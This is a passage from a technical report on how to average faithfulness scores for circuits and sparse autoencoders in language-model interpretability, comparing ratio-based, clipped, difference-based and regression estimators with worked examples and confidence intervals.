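The full gap is negative when the intact model does worse on the metric than the ablated baseline. Wu and colleagues found this very rarely on their simple grammatical tasks, but it is easier to find among ordinary exam questions.

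Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. For questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, their baseline keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The full gap then measures how much the question contributes to the model's answer. They use three marketing questions, put to the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to illustrate the difficulties. The metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

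| Question | Intact model | Baseline | Circuit | Full gap *g* | Recovered gap *h* | Fidelity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.57 |
| Sum | | | | 0.33 | −0.70 | |

The gaps follow from the published metric values. The ratios are the published ones, which differ slightly from *h*/*g* because of rounding.

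On question 2, seeing the question lowers the correct option's lead from 0.39 to 0.17 in the model and to 0.09 in the circuit. The ratio of 1.32 describes this reasonably well, since the circuit moves in the same direction as the model but goes somewhat too far. The baseline can also be far from chance. On question 3, the model prefers the correct option by 0.53 before it sees the question, which Wu and Barez attribute to a bias towards certain answer positions.

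The mean of ratios is (2.15 + 1.32 − 1.57)/3 = 0.63. The ratio of means is −0.70/0.33 = −2.12, which is lower than any of the three ratios. Rounding in the published values could put it anywhere from about −1.9 to −2.4, which is still below all three. When every gap is positive, the ratio of means can't fall outside the range of the individual ratios, because all three averages then pass the mean value test. The three circuits have different sizes, so nobody would report this average as a result, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of questions with gaps of both signs.

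The ratio of means leaves the range because one of its weights is negative. Each question's weight is its full gap divided by 0.33, which gives 0.36, −0.67 and 1.30. The weights still add up to 1, but a higher ratio on question 2 now lowers the score. If the circuit had recovered nothing on that question, the total recovered gap would have been −0.40 and the score would have risen to −1.21.

The mean of ratios keeps its equal weights and stays within the range of the individual ratios. But its value of 0.63 is not very useful, because it averages a circuit that doubles the model's effect, one that slightly exceeds it and one that reverses it. The mean also jumps when a full gap changes sign. If the recovered gap is 0.1, a full gap of 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, and a full gap of −0.001 gives −100.

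One can restore positive weights by reversing the sign of both gaps on every item whose full gap is negative. This leaves each ratio unchanged and produces

$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i|\,r_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

which is −0.10/0.77 = −0.13 for the three questions. The score now measures how far the circuit moves in whichever direction the model moves. The cost is that it no longer compares two totals. If the question helps the model on some items and hurts it on others, the model's total effect may be small, but this formula counts the help and the harm as equally worth explaining. For a study of mechanisms that seems right. For a study of why a model scores well on an exam, it may not be.

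Dropping the items with small or negative gaps would be simpler. This works if such items are rare and scattered at random, but otherwise it changes what the study is about. If the model does better on an item without the question, the question probably misleads it, and explaining those items might well belong in a circuit paper.

### Clipping each score

Wu and Barez propose a different repair, which they call normalized deviation faithfulness. In terms of the fidelity ratio *r*, it is

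$$1-\min\left(|1-r|,\,1\right)$$

The formula caps Wu and colleagues' unfaithfulness measure at 1 and subtracts the result from 1. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 both score 0.8, and any ratio of 0 or less, or of 2 or more, scores 0. Wu and Barez derive it from a measure that averages |1 − *r*| over circuits of different sizes, in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The three questions score 0.00, 0.68 and 0.00, with a mean of 0.23.

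The clipped score works as intended. On 152 astronomy questions, the average of the plain ratios fluctuated so much with circuit size that it was hard to tell whether larger circuits were better, and the clipped score was much steadier. With clipping, overshoot on one question cannot offset shortfall on another, and no single question can move the mean by more than 1/*n*.

But clipping only hides the size of an error. The formula still divides by the full gap, so small gaps still distort the score, though only downward and by a limited amount. On question 1, the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, which exceeds the full gap of 0.12, so the score is 0. The same difference on question 3 would have scored 0.67. For prompts A, B and C from the earlier example, the clipped scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and their mean is 0.57. Prompt C scores zero even though the circuit's error in logits is smallest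 there. This prompt made the unclipped mean of ratios overstate the circuit's performance, and it makes the clipped mean understate it.

Clipping also gives the same score to a circuit that does nothing and one that does harm. Questions 1 and 3 have ratios of 2.15 and −1.57, and both score 0.

Clipping also changes what an average near zero means. Random circuits and the leftovers outside a discovered circuit score 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice questions. Wu and Barez explain that the options alone lead the model to favour some letters, so even a poor circuit will come fairly close to the model on a few questions. Its bad misses on the others count as 0 rather than as negative numbers, so they can't cancel out the positive scores. A reader has to compare a clipped score with a random circuit's score, because an uninformative circuit no longer averages 0.

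This affects the paper's main result, an average score of about 0.6 on MMLU for the best of ten candidate circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges. Wu and Barez describe this as recovering about 60% of the model's performance. But the score isn't a share of performance, because a ratio of 1.4 also scores 0.6, and so does a set of questions on which 60% of the circuits are perfect and the rest fail completely. The result is still well above the random level of 0.1 to 0.2.

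There is some evidence that the clipped score tracks something useful. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences where GPT-2 small strongly favoured one gender, ranked each sentence's circuits by this score, and switched off the gender-related features they found in the best and worst circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. They didn't also rank the circuits by an unclipped distance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for measuring faithfulness than for clipping.

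Other researchers leave the values unclipped. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces how models refuse requests and flatter their users, reports faithfulness above 100% as overshoot. This is a good policy for single scores, but an average of unclipped scores can still hide errors, because overshoot in one score can offset a shortfall in another.

### Adding up the errors before dividing

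The sign problem and the small-gap problem both go away if one adds up absolute errors and divides by the total size of the gaps:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i |g_i-h_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

Forecasters call this formula the weighted absolute percentage error. It is the average of |1 − *r*|, with each item weighted by the size of its full gap. The error *E* is 0 when the circuit matches the model on every item and 1 when it stays at the baseline on every item. So 1 − *E*, like the fidelity ratio, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at the baseline. The formula can include items with a full gap of zero, because it adds their errors to the numerator without dividing by their individual gaps.

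| Score | Prompts A, B and C | Three marketing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 1.57 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of means | 0.90 | −2.12 |
| Ratio of means with absolute gaps as weights | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| Mean of clipped scores | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 1 − *E* | 0.84 | −0.70 |

For prompts A, B and C, the errors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1.0, and the full gaps add up to 6.1. The score of 0.84 is lower than the ratio of means because the overshoot on prompt C no longer offsets part of the shortfall on A and B. For the marketing questions, the errors add up to 1.31 and the absolute gaps to 0.77. The score is negative because the circuits are further from the model than the baseline is.

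However, taking absolute values removes the direction of the errors, so *E* doesn't distinguish between leaving out helpful components and leaving out harmful ones. Random errors also add up instead of averaging out, which matters if the ablation uses randomly chosen inputs. Like the ratio of means, *E* depends on units and gives more weight to items with large gaps, so it suits prompts from one task better than a mixture of tasks. Also, 1 − *E* has no lower limit.

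*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a squared version of this score, 1 minus the ratio of summed squared errors to summed squared reference values. Squaring gives large values much more weight. A prompt with a gap of 4 has 40 times the weight of a prompt with a gap of 0.1 in *E*, and 1,600 times the weight in the squared version. For prompts A, B and C, the squared version gives 0.98 because prompt A has 80% of the weight.

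### What counts as zero

All the scores so far depend on the ablated baseline, and a bad enough baseline makes any explanation look good. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the model. When they substituted its reconstruction for the true activations, the loss recovered was 98.2%. But GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

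The two figures describe the same increase in loss. The first compares it with the increase caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes its results to the next, so zeroing it deletes everything the earlier layers computed. The loss becomes so large that almost any other increase looks small by comparison. They concluded that even a very poor explanation can get a high score this way.

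The second figure compares the increase in loss with the slow progress that comes from training larger models. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for instance, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. That increase is trivial compared with the loss of a wrecked model, but it represents a large difference in model quality.

Gao and colleagues considered the compute comparison the more natural measure. It needs no ablated baseline, but it does need a curve of loss against compute for models of the same kind, which most outside researchers don't have. The averaging method also still matters. Because the curve isn't a straight line, converting the average loss to compute gives a different result from averaging the compute figures for each dataset.

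Mean ablation is an alternative that takes less compute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had already used it on the indirect object task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. To test whether a dictionary captures everything relevant to the task, they removed the reconstructed part of each activation, leaving the average activation and whatever the dictionary had missed. They then divided the resulting drop in logit difference by the drop from mean ablation alone. The two drops are equal if the dictionary has captured everything relevant.

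An average activation is a stricter baseline than zero because a dictionary can output the average whatever the input. Suppose zeroing an activation adds 5 to the loss and replacing it with its average adds 4. A dictionary that always returned the average would have a loss recovered of 20% against zero and 0% against the mean. The 0% is the better description because the dictionary's output contains no information about individual inputs.

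Zero ablation is still common. Karvonen and colleagues use it in their benchmark. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) also uses it, and takes a higher score to mean that the SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that loss recovered under zero ablation is not comparable to loss recovered under mean ablation.

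### How a baseline can reverse a ranking

With a mean of ratios, changing the baseline can change which dictionary scores highest, as well as raise or lower all the scores. Agreeing on a shared baseline doesn't remove this problem, because the ranking may depend on which baseline researchers choose.

In this invented example, two dictionaries, X and Y, each replace the same activation on two datasets. X adds 0.1 to the loss on the first dataset and 0.4 on the second. Y adds 0.2 and 0.25. The full gaps are 4 and 5 with zero ablation, and 1 and 4 with mean ablation.

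| Score | Zero ablation: X | Zero ablation: Y | Mean ablation: X | Mean ablation: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity ratio, dataset 1 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Fidelity ratio, dataset 2 | 0.920 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| Mean of ratios | 0.948 | **0.950** | **0.900** | 0.869 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 0.947 | **0.950** | **0.900** | 0.866 |
| Ratio of means | 0.944 | **0.950** | 0.900 | **0.910** |
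| Geometric mean of unrecovered fractions (lower is better) | **0.045** | 0.050 | **0.100** | 0.112 |

The better dictionary in each pair is in bold. The mean of ratios and the geometric mean of the ratios both rank Y higher under zero ablation and X higher under mean ablation. The ratio of means ranks Y higher under both ablations, and the geometric mean of the unrecovered fractions ranks X higher under both.

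To see why, write $d_i = g_i - h_i$ for the loss that a dictionary adds on dataset *i*. The baseline loss appears in both gaps and cancels, so $d_i$ is just the loss with the dictionary minus the loss of the intact model. Only the full gap $g_i$ still depends on the baseline. The fidelity ratio is $1 - d_i/g_i$, and the averages become

$$\bar r = 1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{d_i}{g_i},\qquad R = 1-\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i g_i},\qquad U=\frac{\left(\prod_i d_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i g_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

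where *U* is the geometric mean of the unrecovered fractions.

Both dictionaries have the same denominator in *R*. As long as it is positive, the dictionary with the smaller total added loss ranks first, which is Y, with 0.45 to X's 0.50. They also share a denominator in *U*, so the one with the smaller product of added losses ranks first, which is X, with 0.04 to Y's 0.05. Changing the baseline changes the scores but not their order or the relative difference between them. X loses 11% more than Y by the ratio of means and 11% less by the geometric mean.

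The mean of ratios has no common denominator to take out. The difference between the two dictionaries is

$$\bar r_X-\bar r_Y=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{d_i^{\,Y}-d_i^{\,X}}{g_i}$$

so each dataset's difference in added loss has the weight 1/$g_i$. X is better by 0.1 on the first dataset and worse by 0.15 on the second. It wins if 0.1/$g_1$ is greater than 0.15/$g_2$, that is, if the second gap is more than 1.5 times the first. With zero ablation it is 1.25 times as large, and with mean ablation it is 4 times as large. The ranking changes because mean ablation shrinks the first gap much more than the second. If it had halved both, the order would have stayed the same.

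A ranking of two dictionaries by mean of ratios therefore holds under every possible baseline only if one dictionary adds no more loss than the other on every dataset. Otherwise, some set of gaps would reverse the ranking. Researchers can check whether realistic baselines do this by scoring their dictionaries with both zero and mean ablation.

The proof covers less for circuits. An SAE's reconstruction doesn't depend on how someone later ablates the model for comparison, but a circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit with ablated activations. Changing the ablation therefore changes the circuit's own performance as well as the zero point. For example, the 26-head circuit for indirect objects scored much lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. No choice of average can remove this dependence. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* acknowledges it by using the term "reconstruction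 circuit" for a circuit found between two chosen endpoints, such as a normal run and a run with the model's refusal direction removed. The term doesn't imply that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour in the same way.

### Recovered and unrecovered fractions

The two geometric means in the table can rank dictionaries differently even with a single baseline. Suppose one dictionary recovers 0.99 and 0.90 on two datasets, and another recovers 0.95 on both. The geometric means of the recovered fractions are 0.944 and 0.950, so the second dictionary ranks higher. The unrecovered fractions are 0.01 and 0.10 for the first dictionary, and 0.05 on both datasets for the second. Their geometric means, where lower is better, are 0.032 and 0.050, so the first dictionary ranks higher.

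An arithmetic mean gives the same ranking whether it averages the recovered fraction *r* or the unrecovered fraction 1 − *r*, because the mean of 1 − *r* is always 1 minus the mean of *r*. A geometric mean can give different rankings because it compares values by proportion, and the same change is a different proportion of *r* than of 1 − *r*. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the recovered fraction by 4% but cuts the unrecovered fraction to a fifth. Going from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the recovered fraction by 5% and doubles the unrecovered one. The gain and the loss nearly balance when measured on the recovered fraction, but the gain is much larger when measured on the unrecovered fraction.

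Price index theory doesn't help choose between averaging the recovered fractions and averaging the unrecovered ones, because its tests only determine how to average a ratio that has already been chosen. The choice doesn't come up with prices, since nobody would want to average the 0.1 missing from a price relative of 0.9. The proof that singled out the geometric mean applies to full and recovered gaps, but it works equally well with full gaps and added losses, and it then singles out the geometric mean of the unrecovered fractions.

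For good dictionaries, the unrecovered fraction seems more informative than the recovered fraction. When recovered fractions are near 1, their geometric mean hardly differs from their arithmetic mean, and an improvement from 98% to 99% is barely visible although it halves the damage. The ranking by geometric mean of unrecovered fractions also doesn't depend on the baseline, as shown above, or on the units of each item, since rescaling one item multiplies every dictionary's product by the same factor.

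If a dictionary adds no loss on one dataset, its unrecovered fraction there is 0, which makes the geometric mean of its unrecovered fractions 0 too, however badly it does on other datasets. This unfairly perfect score is worse than the unfairly bad one produced by a zero among the recovered fractions. A floor would prevent it, but would again require choosing an arbitrary small number. If a circuit overshoots, its unrecovered fraction is negative and the geometric mean breaks down again. The method is therefore much better suited to SAEs scored on whole datasets, where the added loss is almost always positive, than to circuits scored on single prompts.

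### Differences in place of ratios

Economists also encounter negative values. If a company's profit goes from −10 to 20, the ratio of −2 is not a sensible measure of the change. Diewert's *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather than Ratios* (2005) develops a version of index theory for such cases. An ordinary price index multiplied by a quantity index gives the ratio between two periods' total values. Diewert instead uses price and quantity "indicators", which add up to the difference between the two values.

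The best known of them goes back to an article by T. L. Bennet in 1920. If a product's price changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and its quantity from $q_0$ to $q_1$, then

$$p_1q_1-p_0q_0=\tfrac12(q_0+q_1)(p_1-p_0)+\tfrac12(p_0+p_1)(q_1-q_0)$$

The first term is the part of the change due to price, and the second is the part due to quantity. If a shop sells 10 units at a price of 2 and later 12 units at a price of 3, its revenue rises by 16, of which 11 is due to price and 5 to quantity. The equation still holds if some of the numbers are zero or negative, so an accountant can apply it to profits by entering costs as negative quantities.

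For fidelity scores there are no quantities, and the simplest counterpart is the average difference between the recovered and the full gap:

$$D(g,h)=\frac1n\sum_i(h_i-g_i)$$

The average difference passes additive versions of the main tests. It is 0 if the circuit recovers every gap exactly. Exchanging the two lists reverses its sign, and differences add up along a chain, so *D*(*g*, *h*) + *D*(*h*, *k*) = *D*(*g*, *k*). None of this requires positive gaps. For the three marketing questions, the average difference is −0.34, which means the circuits' lead for the correct option is on average 0.34 lower than the model's. This is easier to understand than a fidelity of −212%.

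The baseline also cancels in $h_i - g_i$, which is the metric for the circuit minus the metric for the intact model, so no one has to decide what a score of 0 means. For a circuit, though, the choice of ablation still affects its run. SAE researchers already use the same quantity for losses. Gao and colleagues report the increase in cross-entropy over a perfect reconstruction, which is −*D* with the sign convention for losses, and convert this increase into compute.

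Positive and negative differences can still cancel, which averaging $|h_i - g_i|$ instead would prevent. A more serious drawback is that differences have units. Averaging them over one task measured in logits and another measured in probabilities gives a meaningless number, whereas a ratio of means over the two would only be badly weighted. Even within one task, a difference doesn't show whether an error is large. For prompts A, B and C, *D* is −0.20 logits, which would be a small error if the model's effect were 10 logits and a total failure if it were 0.2. Reporting the mean full gap next to the difference solves this. Here the gap is 2.03 logits, and −0.20 divided by 2.03 is −0.10, which is the ratio of means minus 1. Readers who prefer another baseline for an SAE can then divide the same difference by a different gap.

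## Which average is the best estimate

A set of test prompts is usually a sample. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 indirect object prompts from 15 templates, and a second run of the generator would have filled in other names and given a slightly different score. The reported average is therefore also an estimate of how the circuit would do on all such prompts, and one can choose the formula that estimates this most accurately. Price statisticians call this the stochastic approach, and it requires deciding what the average should estimate.

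### Three quantities to estimate

Let E stand for the average over the whole population of prompts. There are three candidates:

$$\frac{E[h]}{E[g]},\qquad E\!\left[\frac{h}{g}\right],\qquad \exp\!\left(E\!\left[\ln\frac{h}{g}\right]\right)$$

If the population quantities exist, then as the sample grows, the ratio of means approaches the share of the model's total behaviour that the circuit recovers, the mean of ratios approaches the population mean of the fidelity ratios, and the sample geometric mean approaches their population geometric mean.

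Suppose half of all prompts have a full gap of 4 and a recovered gap of 3.6, for a fidelity ratio of 0.9. The other half have a full gap of 1 and a recovered gap of 0.5, for a ratio of 0.5. A researcher who tests only two prompts, chosen at random, gets two of the first kind a quarter of the time, two of the second kind a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time.

| Formula | Value for the whole population | Average result with two prompts |
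|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of means | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Only the mean of ratios is unbiased for its own target. The ratio of means is too low here, but its bias would be under 0.001 with 100 prompts. The geometric mean is slightly too high for its own target and slightly too low for the mean fidelity ratio. More data would remove these biases but not the differences in the middle column, so no formula is unbiased in general.

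### Error models in price statistics

Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, treats each price relative as a noisy measurement of general inflation. Least squares gives the Carli index if each relative equals a common value plus an error of constant variance, and the Jevons index if the logarithm of each relative equals the logarithm of the common value plus such an error.

Levell considers the logarithmic model the more realistic account of how prices arise, but he doesn't think that is enough to justify the Jevons index, because a statistician may want to estimate the mean price relative. The Jevons index is a downward-biased estimate of that mean even when the logarithmic model is true, a point he credits to Greenlees. If the log errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the mean relative is exp(*s*²/2) times the geometric mean. Likewise, someone who believes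 that a circuit's errors are multiplicative may still want to know its mean fidelity ratio.

A biased formula can still be more accurate than an unbiased one if its results vary less from sample to sample. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose fidelity ratios are log-normal with a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, and the target is that mean. The geometric mean varies less than the mean of ratios but is biased, and its bias remains as the sample grows and the variance of both shrinks. It therefore has the lower mean squared error for up to seven prompts, and the mean of ratios does from eight prompts on.

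Levell ran this comparison on real prices and found that neither the Carli nor the Jevons index was better in general. He used purchases that British households scanned at home between January and October 2010, with 518 price quotes a month for alcohol and 2,319 for bread, and drew 30,000 random samples at each of seven sizes from 20 to 200. Both formulas are biased estimators of his target, the mean price relative weighted by spending. The Jevons index always had the lower variance. With January as the base month, it also had the lower mean squared error for alcohol in every month. For bread, the Carli index did better in June at every sample size, and the Jevons did better in February, May and July. The results also changed with the base month, and Elliot and colleagues had earlier found that the Carli tended to do better for alcohol over a longer period.

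Circuit papers often use far more than 200 prompts. With that many, the choice of target usually matters more than the formula's variance, unless the fidelity ratios are extremely scattered.

### Weights that fit the errors

Regression theory gives a more specific answer if the circuit recovers a common share θ of every gap, apart from random errors:

$$h_i=\theta g_i+e_i$$

The errors are uncorrelated and have mean zero for every gap size. Their variance is $\sigma^2 v_i$, where $v_i$ may depend on $g_i$. In this model E[*h*]/E[*g*] and E[*h*/*g*] both equal θ, so the ratio of means and the mean of ratios both estimate θ and differ only in precision.

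Consider any estimator of the form $\sum_i c_i h_i$, with weights that depend only on the full gaps. It is unbiased if $\sum_i c_i g_i=1$, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i c_i^2 v_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$1=\Big(\sum_i c_i g_i\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_i c_i^2 v_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{v_i}\Big)$$

so the variance can't be lower than $\sigma^2/\sum_i (g_i^2/v_i)$. It reaches that minimum when each $c_i$ is proportional to $g_i/v_i$, which gives the best linear unbiased estimator:

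$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i g_ih_i/v_i}{\sum_i g_i^2/v_i}$$

If the error variance is constant, the best estimate is $\sum gh/\sum g^2$, the slope of a least-squares line through the origin. If the variance is proportional to $g$, it is the ratio of means, which survey statisticians call the ratio estimator. If the variance is proportional to $g^2$, it is the mean of ratios. These results are standard, but their application to circuits is this report's own derivation.

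The table gives the standard errors of the three estimators for full gaps of 4, 2 and 0.1, as on prompts A, B and C. The errors are in multiples of σ, whose meaning differs between rows, so they can only be compared within a row. The smallest in each row is in bold.

| Error variance | Slope Σ*gh*/Σ*g*² | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | **0.22** | 0.28 | 3.34 |
| Proportional to *g* | 0.42 | **0.40** | 1.09 |
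| Proportional to *g*² | 0.82 | 0.73 | **0.58** |

The ratio of means is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how the errors behave. Its standard error is 27% above the minimum in both the top and bottom rows. In general, its standard error in those two rows is $\sqrt{1+v_g}$ times the minimum, where $v_g$ is the relative variance of the full gaps. The mean of ratios is best in the bottom row, but in the top row its standard error is 15 times the minimum, because it divides the error on prompt C by 0.1.

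The geometric mean comes from a different model, in which *h* equals θ*g* times a log-normal error whose logarithm averages zero. The logarithm of each fidelity ratio is then ln θ plus a normal error, and the best estimate of ln θ is the average of these logarithms. The errors again grow in proportion to *g*, but they are skewed and can never make a recovered gap negative. Here θ is the geometric target, so the mean fidelity ratio is higher than θ.

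All these models assume that the recovered gap is zero on average when the full gap is zero. Franz warns against taking this for granted in *Ratios* (2007), a guide for experimental scientists. He cites Tanner (1949), among other examples, on the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat. This volume rises with body weight along a straight line that starts above zero, so a medical standard based on the average ratio of volume to weight automatically puts light people above the norm and heavy people below it.

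Prompts A and B also break the assumption, because the circuit falls short by the same 0.4 logits on both. A line fitted with an intercept has a slope of 1 and describes them better than any of the three averages. But any two points lie on a line, so a researcher would need many more prompts to conclude that a real circuit has a constant shortfall.

### How circuit errors grow with the gap

Wu and colleagues found that absolute errors tend to rise and relative errors tend to fall as the full gap grows. This suggests that the error variance grows more slowly than *g*², which counts against the mean of ratios as an estimator of a common θ.

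The evidence is indirect, however. Rank correlations show the direction of a trend but not its rate, so they are consistent with both a variance proportional to *g* and one that hardly grows. They also use the distance between circuit and model, |*h* − *g*|, rather than the scatter around θ*g*. If a circuit recovers 80% of every gap plus some noise of constant size, its absolute error tends to rise with the gap even though the noise doesn't. If a circuit is instead 0.4 below the gap on every prompt, its relative error falls as the gap grows, even though there is no scatter. In the main analysis, each prompt also had its own circuit, whereas the regression model describes one circuit on many prompts.

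Researchers could check their own data more directly by estimating θ, calculating the residuals $h_i-\hat\theta g_i$, and regressing the logarithm of the squared residuals on the logarithm of the full gap. A slope near 0 would suggest using the least-squares slope, a slope near 1 the ratio of means, and a slope near 2 the mean of ratios. They should first plot *h* against *g*, since an intercept would distort the residuals.

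### Averages without an expected value

Small gaps can make the mean of ratios imprecise and, worse, the expected value it is supposed to estimate may not exist. von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, note that E[*h*/*g*] does not exist if *g* and *h* are normally distributed. The same is true of other distributions if gaps can fall arbitrarily close to zero without becoming very rare there, and the recovered gap doesn't shrink along with them.

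For example, suppose the chance that a full gap lies within *x* logits of zero is 0.02*x*, and the recovered gap on such prompts is about 0.5 logits in size. The fidelity ratio then exceeds *t* in size when the full gap is within 0.5/*t* of zero, which has probability 0.01/*t*. Ratios ten times as large are only ten times as rare, so ratios from 100 to 1,000 add as much to the average size as ratios from 10 to 100, and the same holds for every later range, which makes the average size infinite.

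A larger test set doesn't make it less likely that a single prompt will shift the score by more than 0.1. To shift the average of *n* ratios by that much, a prompt must have a ratio above 0.1*n*. The expected number of such prompts is *n* × 0.01/(0.1*n*) = 0.1. About one test set in ten will therefore contain such a prompt, whether the set has a thousand prompts or a million.

The standard error is no longer reliable either. It normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but here the largest ratio in the sample grows roughly in proportion to *n*, which cancels the gain. Any particular test set still gives a finite standard error, but its size mostly depends on whether the sample happened to include an extreme prompt. If it didn't, the standard error will be misleadingly small. In Franz's extreme case, where *g* and *h* are independent normal variables with mean zero, the mean of any number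 of ratios is exactly as variable as a single ratio.

Some researchers exclude items with tiny denominators. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a study of models' step-by-step reasoning, drops items on which the model's logit difference is below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value, to keep floating-point errors from inflating the scores. The filter affected a negligible share of the data. It would do little about the statistical problem, because in the example above it would remove about two prompts in 100 million and still allow ratios of up to 500,000.

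In simulations with normally distributed data, Franz found that trimming the most extreme ratios made their average much less variable, but it remained a biased estimate of E[*h*]/E[*g*]. He considers averaging individual ratios justified only if the denominator stays well away from zero and the scatter of the numerator grows in proportion to the denominator.

Researchers can also test a circuit without dividing. One test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) counts how often the circuit scores higher or lower than the model. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time. Tiny gaps can't distort this count. Two circuits that researchers had built into models passed the test, and all four circuits discovered in trained models failed it. But the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always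 0.001 logits too low fails, while one that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes.

### Confidence intervals

The ratio of means avoids most of this trouble, because it divides only by the mean gap, but it does have a small bias. Since *R* times the sample's mean full gap $\bar g$ is the mean recovered gap, the definition of covariance gives

$$E[R]-\frac{E[h]}{E[g]}=-\frac{\operatorname{cov}(R,\bar g)}{E[g]}$$

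A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the bias, as a fraction of the standard error of *R*, is at most the relative standard deviation of the full gaps divided by √*n*. If the full gaps vary as much as on prompts A, B and C, the bias is at most 8% of the standard error for 100 prompts. Franz lists corrections that Beale, Tin, Durbin and Rao proposed between 1959 and 1981, but says they don't seem to do much better in practice than the plain ratio.

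The simplest confidence interval comes from a linear approximation, which Franz calls the Taylor method and others the delta method. The standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}(R)\approx\frac1{\bar g}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (h_i-Rg_i)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Fieller's method, from the 1940s, needs no such approximation. If θ is the true ratio E[*h*]/E[*g*], the differences $h_i-\theta g_i$ average zero over the population. The method therefore applies a *t*-test to these differences for every possible θ. The values that the test doesn't reject form the confidence set, which is exact if *g* and *h* are jointly normal.

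The 95% intervals below are for thirty prompts, ten like each of A, B and C. Those for the mean of ratios and the geometric mean are ordinary *t*-intervals, calculated from the ratios and from their logarithms, respectively.

| Formula | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, Taylor | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Ratio of means, Fieller | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Geometric mean | 1.29 | 1.03 to 1.62 |
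| Mean of ratios | 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.95 |

The interval for the mean of ratios is about twelve times as wide as those for the ratio of means. It also doesn't overlap with them, because the two formulas estimate different quantities.

The Taylor and Fieller intervals diverge when the mean full gap is close to zero. For the three marketing questions in the last section, the mean full gap is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.19. The ratio of means is −2.12, and its Taylor interval runs from about −17 to 13, while its Fieller interval is the entire number line.

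von Luxburg and Franz explain this geometrically. Plot the mean full gap on the horizontal axis and the mean recovered gap on the vertical axis. The ratio of means is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Now draw an ellipse around the point to represent the sampling error. The lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have the slopes that bound Fieller's interval. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, some of the possible slopes are infinite, and if it contains the origin, every slope is possible.

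Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that any method that always gives finite intervals for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, so a valid method must sometimes give infinite ones. Franz considers the Taylor method adequate if the standard error of the mean denominator is less than a third of that mean. In the thirty-prompt example, the standard error is about a seventh of the mean.

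The bootstrap is an alternative when the data are far from normal. One draws *n* prompts from the test set with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The study of step-by-step reasoning used 10,000 resamples, with a correction for bias and skewness. For a ratio of means, each prompt's *g* and *h* must be resampled as a pair. Because they rise and fall together, resampling them separately in the thirty-prompt example would make the interval about twelve times too wide.

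The ordinary bootstrap also gives only finite intervals, so it fails when the mean gap is near zero. For such cases, Franz recommends Hwang's version, which bootstraps the *t*-statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio. Neither version fixes a mean of ratios that has no expected value, because a bootstrap can only reuse the extreme prompts already in the sample.

All these intervals also assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts from the same template aren't. Levell notes that price relatives aren't independent either, which makes it impossible to calculate reliable standard errors for the indices. An interval from resampled prompts applies to new prompts from the same templates, and it would be too narrow for a claim about indirect objects in general.

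### Sampling error in the circuit itself

The intervals so far also treat the circuit as given, although an algorithm usually finds it from a sample of prompts and could find a different one from another sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the exact effect of patching an edge in GPT-2 small varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effect with a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

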